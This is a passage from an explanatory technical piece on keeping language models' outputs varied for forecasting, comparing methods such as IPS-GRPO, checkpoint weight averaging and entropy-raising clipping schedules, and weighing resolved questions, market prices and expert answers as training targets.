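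This could be useful for forecasting, though Sinha and colleagues did not try it. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for naming the ending that occurs and 0 otherwise. Over many similar closures, the average reward for naming an ending is its true probability. The scaled pushes would then stop when the model named each ending as often as it occurs. On average, the updates are the same as those from training the model to minimise the logarithmic score of the actual ending.

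The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an answer's probability from its share of the sampled group. In a group of eight, the reward for an answer that appears once is multiplied by at most eight, even if the answer's real probability is 1%, and an answer that doesn't appear gets no boost. The method adds little computation and needs no extra model, but it needs a rule for deciding which answers name the same outcome.

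IPS-GRPO was tested on three tasks using puzzles with several valid explanations, all known in advance. It found 44%, 90% and 61% of the explanations, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% for GRPO. The gains are large but depend on the settings. In the first task, IPS-GRPO found 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a matching term to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, the method calculates target shares that rise with the reward, and it penalises the model when its relative probabilities for those answers differ from the targets. On hard optimisation problems, the model's solutions scored 43.9% on a ratio comparing them with near-optimal ones, against 40.1% for GRPO. That is a modest gain in quality and only indirect evidence of variety. The targets also apply to individual texts rather than the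 outcomes they predict, so if seven of eight equally rewarded answers predict negotiation, negotiation still gets seven-eighths of the target.

Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty but apply it only to the proportions among correct answers. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, the penalty is zero. If training quadruples the probability of one correct answer and leaves that of another unchanged, the penalty pushes the two back towards their original ratio. On school mathematics, this method achieved higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety. It would do little for a model that predicts one outcome per question, because only one outcome turns out to be correct, which leaves no proportions among correct answers to preserve.

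### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues found that as supervised fine-tuning on mathematics continued, first-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts peaked early and then fell. They averaged the weights of two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from late in training and one from after the first pass through the data. The averaged model did better than the late checkpoint on both measures.

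A model's average accuracy and its success over several attempts can move in different directions, because the latter also depends on how even its success rates are across problems. Raising the temperature made success rates more even but lowered average accuracy, whereas averaging the weights improved both.

The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than an early or a late checkpoint. This matters because reinforcement learning, even with a KL penalty, tends not to restore variety that the starting model lacks.

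Averaging two models' weights is probably the cheapest of the training remedies, because it requires no new training and produces a single model that costs no more to run. Users of commercial models can't do this because they don't have the weights. The method also isn't guaranteed to work, since averaging weights is not the same as averaging the models' answers, and the main tests were on mathematics with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

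### Keeping token entropy up

A developer can also keep the model from concentrating probability on a few tokens too early in training. Chen, Shi and colleagues change the clipping limits, which restrict how far one batch of training can move a token's probability. In the first half of training, they let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further than those of likely ones, which raises token entropy. In the second half, they let training suppress unlikely tokens more strongly, and entropy falls again.

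On a 2024 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 33.1% of problems, compared with 24.4% for GRPO. A simple entropy bonus lowered the score to 21.6%. But the researchers compared success over many attempts only partway through training, before the schedule had finished lowering entropy again. The results therefore suggest that more exploration improves accuracy, but they do not show that the finished model's outputs are more varied.

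Higher token entropy also does not necessarily produce more outcomes. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, with 35 routes to A and 7 to B. A model that chose all 42 routes equally often would have the highest possible route entropy but would still reach A 83% of the time. A model trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training but eventually went to A almost every time. A model trained with inverse probability scaling continued to reach both, although it used only a few routes to each.

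Forecasts have the same structure, with many ways to word the usual ending and fewer to word a rare one.

### Only one future happens

The survey experiment worked because many people answered the same question. Skobelev and colleagues estimated human diversity from how often two people gave the same answer, using only groups with at least 60 respondents. A single closure of a shipping route has only one ending, so there are no pairs to compare. If a developer trains a model on that closure alone, the best-fitting model assigns the observed ending a probability of 1, whatever its chance was beforehand.

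Many resolved questions can replace the missing sample if they are similar enough, but pooling them can create uncertainty that a good forecaster wouldn't have. Suppose half of all closures involve a weak blockader who always gives up, and the other half involve a strong one who always negotiates. Pooling the closures gives each ending a probability of 50%, but a forecaster who knows whether the blockader is weak or strong should be certain of the ending. The training prompts therefore need to include the details that distinguish the cases, and the model needs enough examples to learn what those details imply.

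Rare endings are hard to learn this way, since an ending with a 1% chance would be missing from more than half of all sets of 60 closures. Resolved questions may also over-represent events that seemed dramatic enough to ask about, and 20 questions about one war provide much less evidence than 20 about separate wars. Scoring-rule rewards, which train a model's stated probabilities on resolved questions, have the same weaknesses.

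**Market prices** give a probability for a single question before anyone knows the answer, which is why Levy used them as less noisy training targets. But a price of 0.03 on an unlikely ending may reflect trading costs or a lack of interest more than anyone's belief, and a model trained on prices would copy that distortion. Prices exist only for outcomes that someone thought to list, so training on them can't teach a model to find the others. A market on whether the route will reopen by March also doesn't show how the different causes might combine.

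**Expert sets** can include endings that have never happened. A developer could ask many experts how the closure might end and fine-tune on their answers, much as Skobelev and colleagues did with surveys. With enough data, the theorem would guarantee that the model was as varied as the experts. Suppose 60% of them name negotiation, 25% escorts and 15% a blockader who gives up. Their collision probability is 0.445, while the true distribution's is 0.275. More answers from the same experts would bring the model closer to their distribution, but the difference of 0.17 between the experts and the true distribution would remain. Experts may also name an ending because it is easy to imagine or recently in the news.

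A developer could use different training targets for listing endings and estimating their probabilities. For the list, the developer could use expert sets and a reward like Darling's, since making every plausible ending equally common does no harm there. For the probabilities, the developer could use resolved questions and a proper scoring rule, then test both parts against the actual outcomes of questions held back from training.
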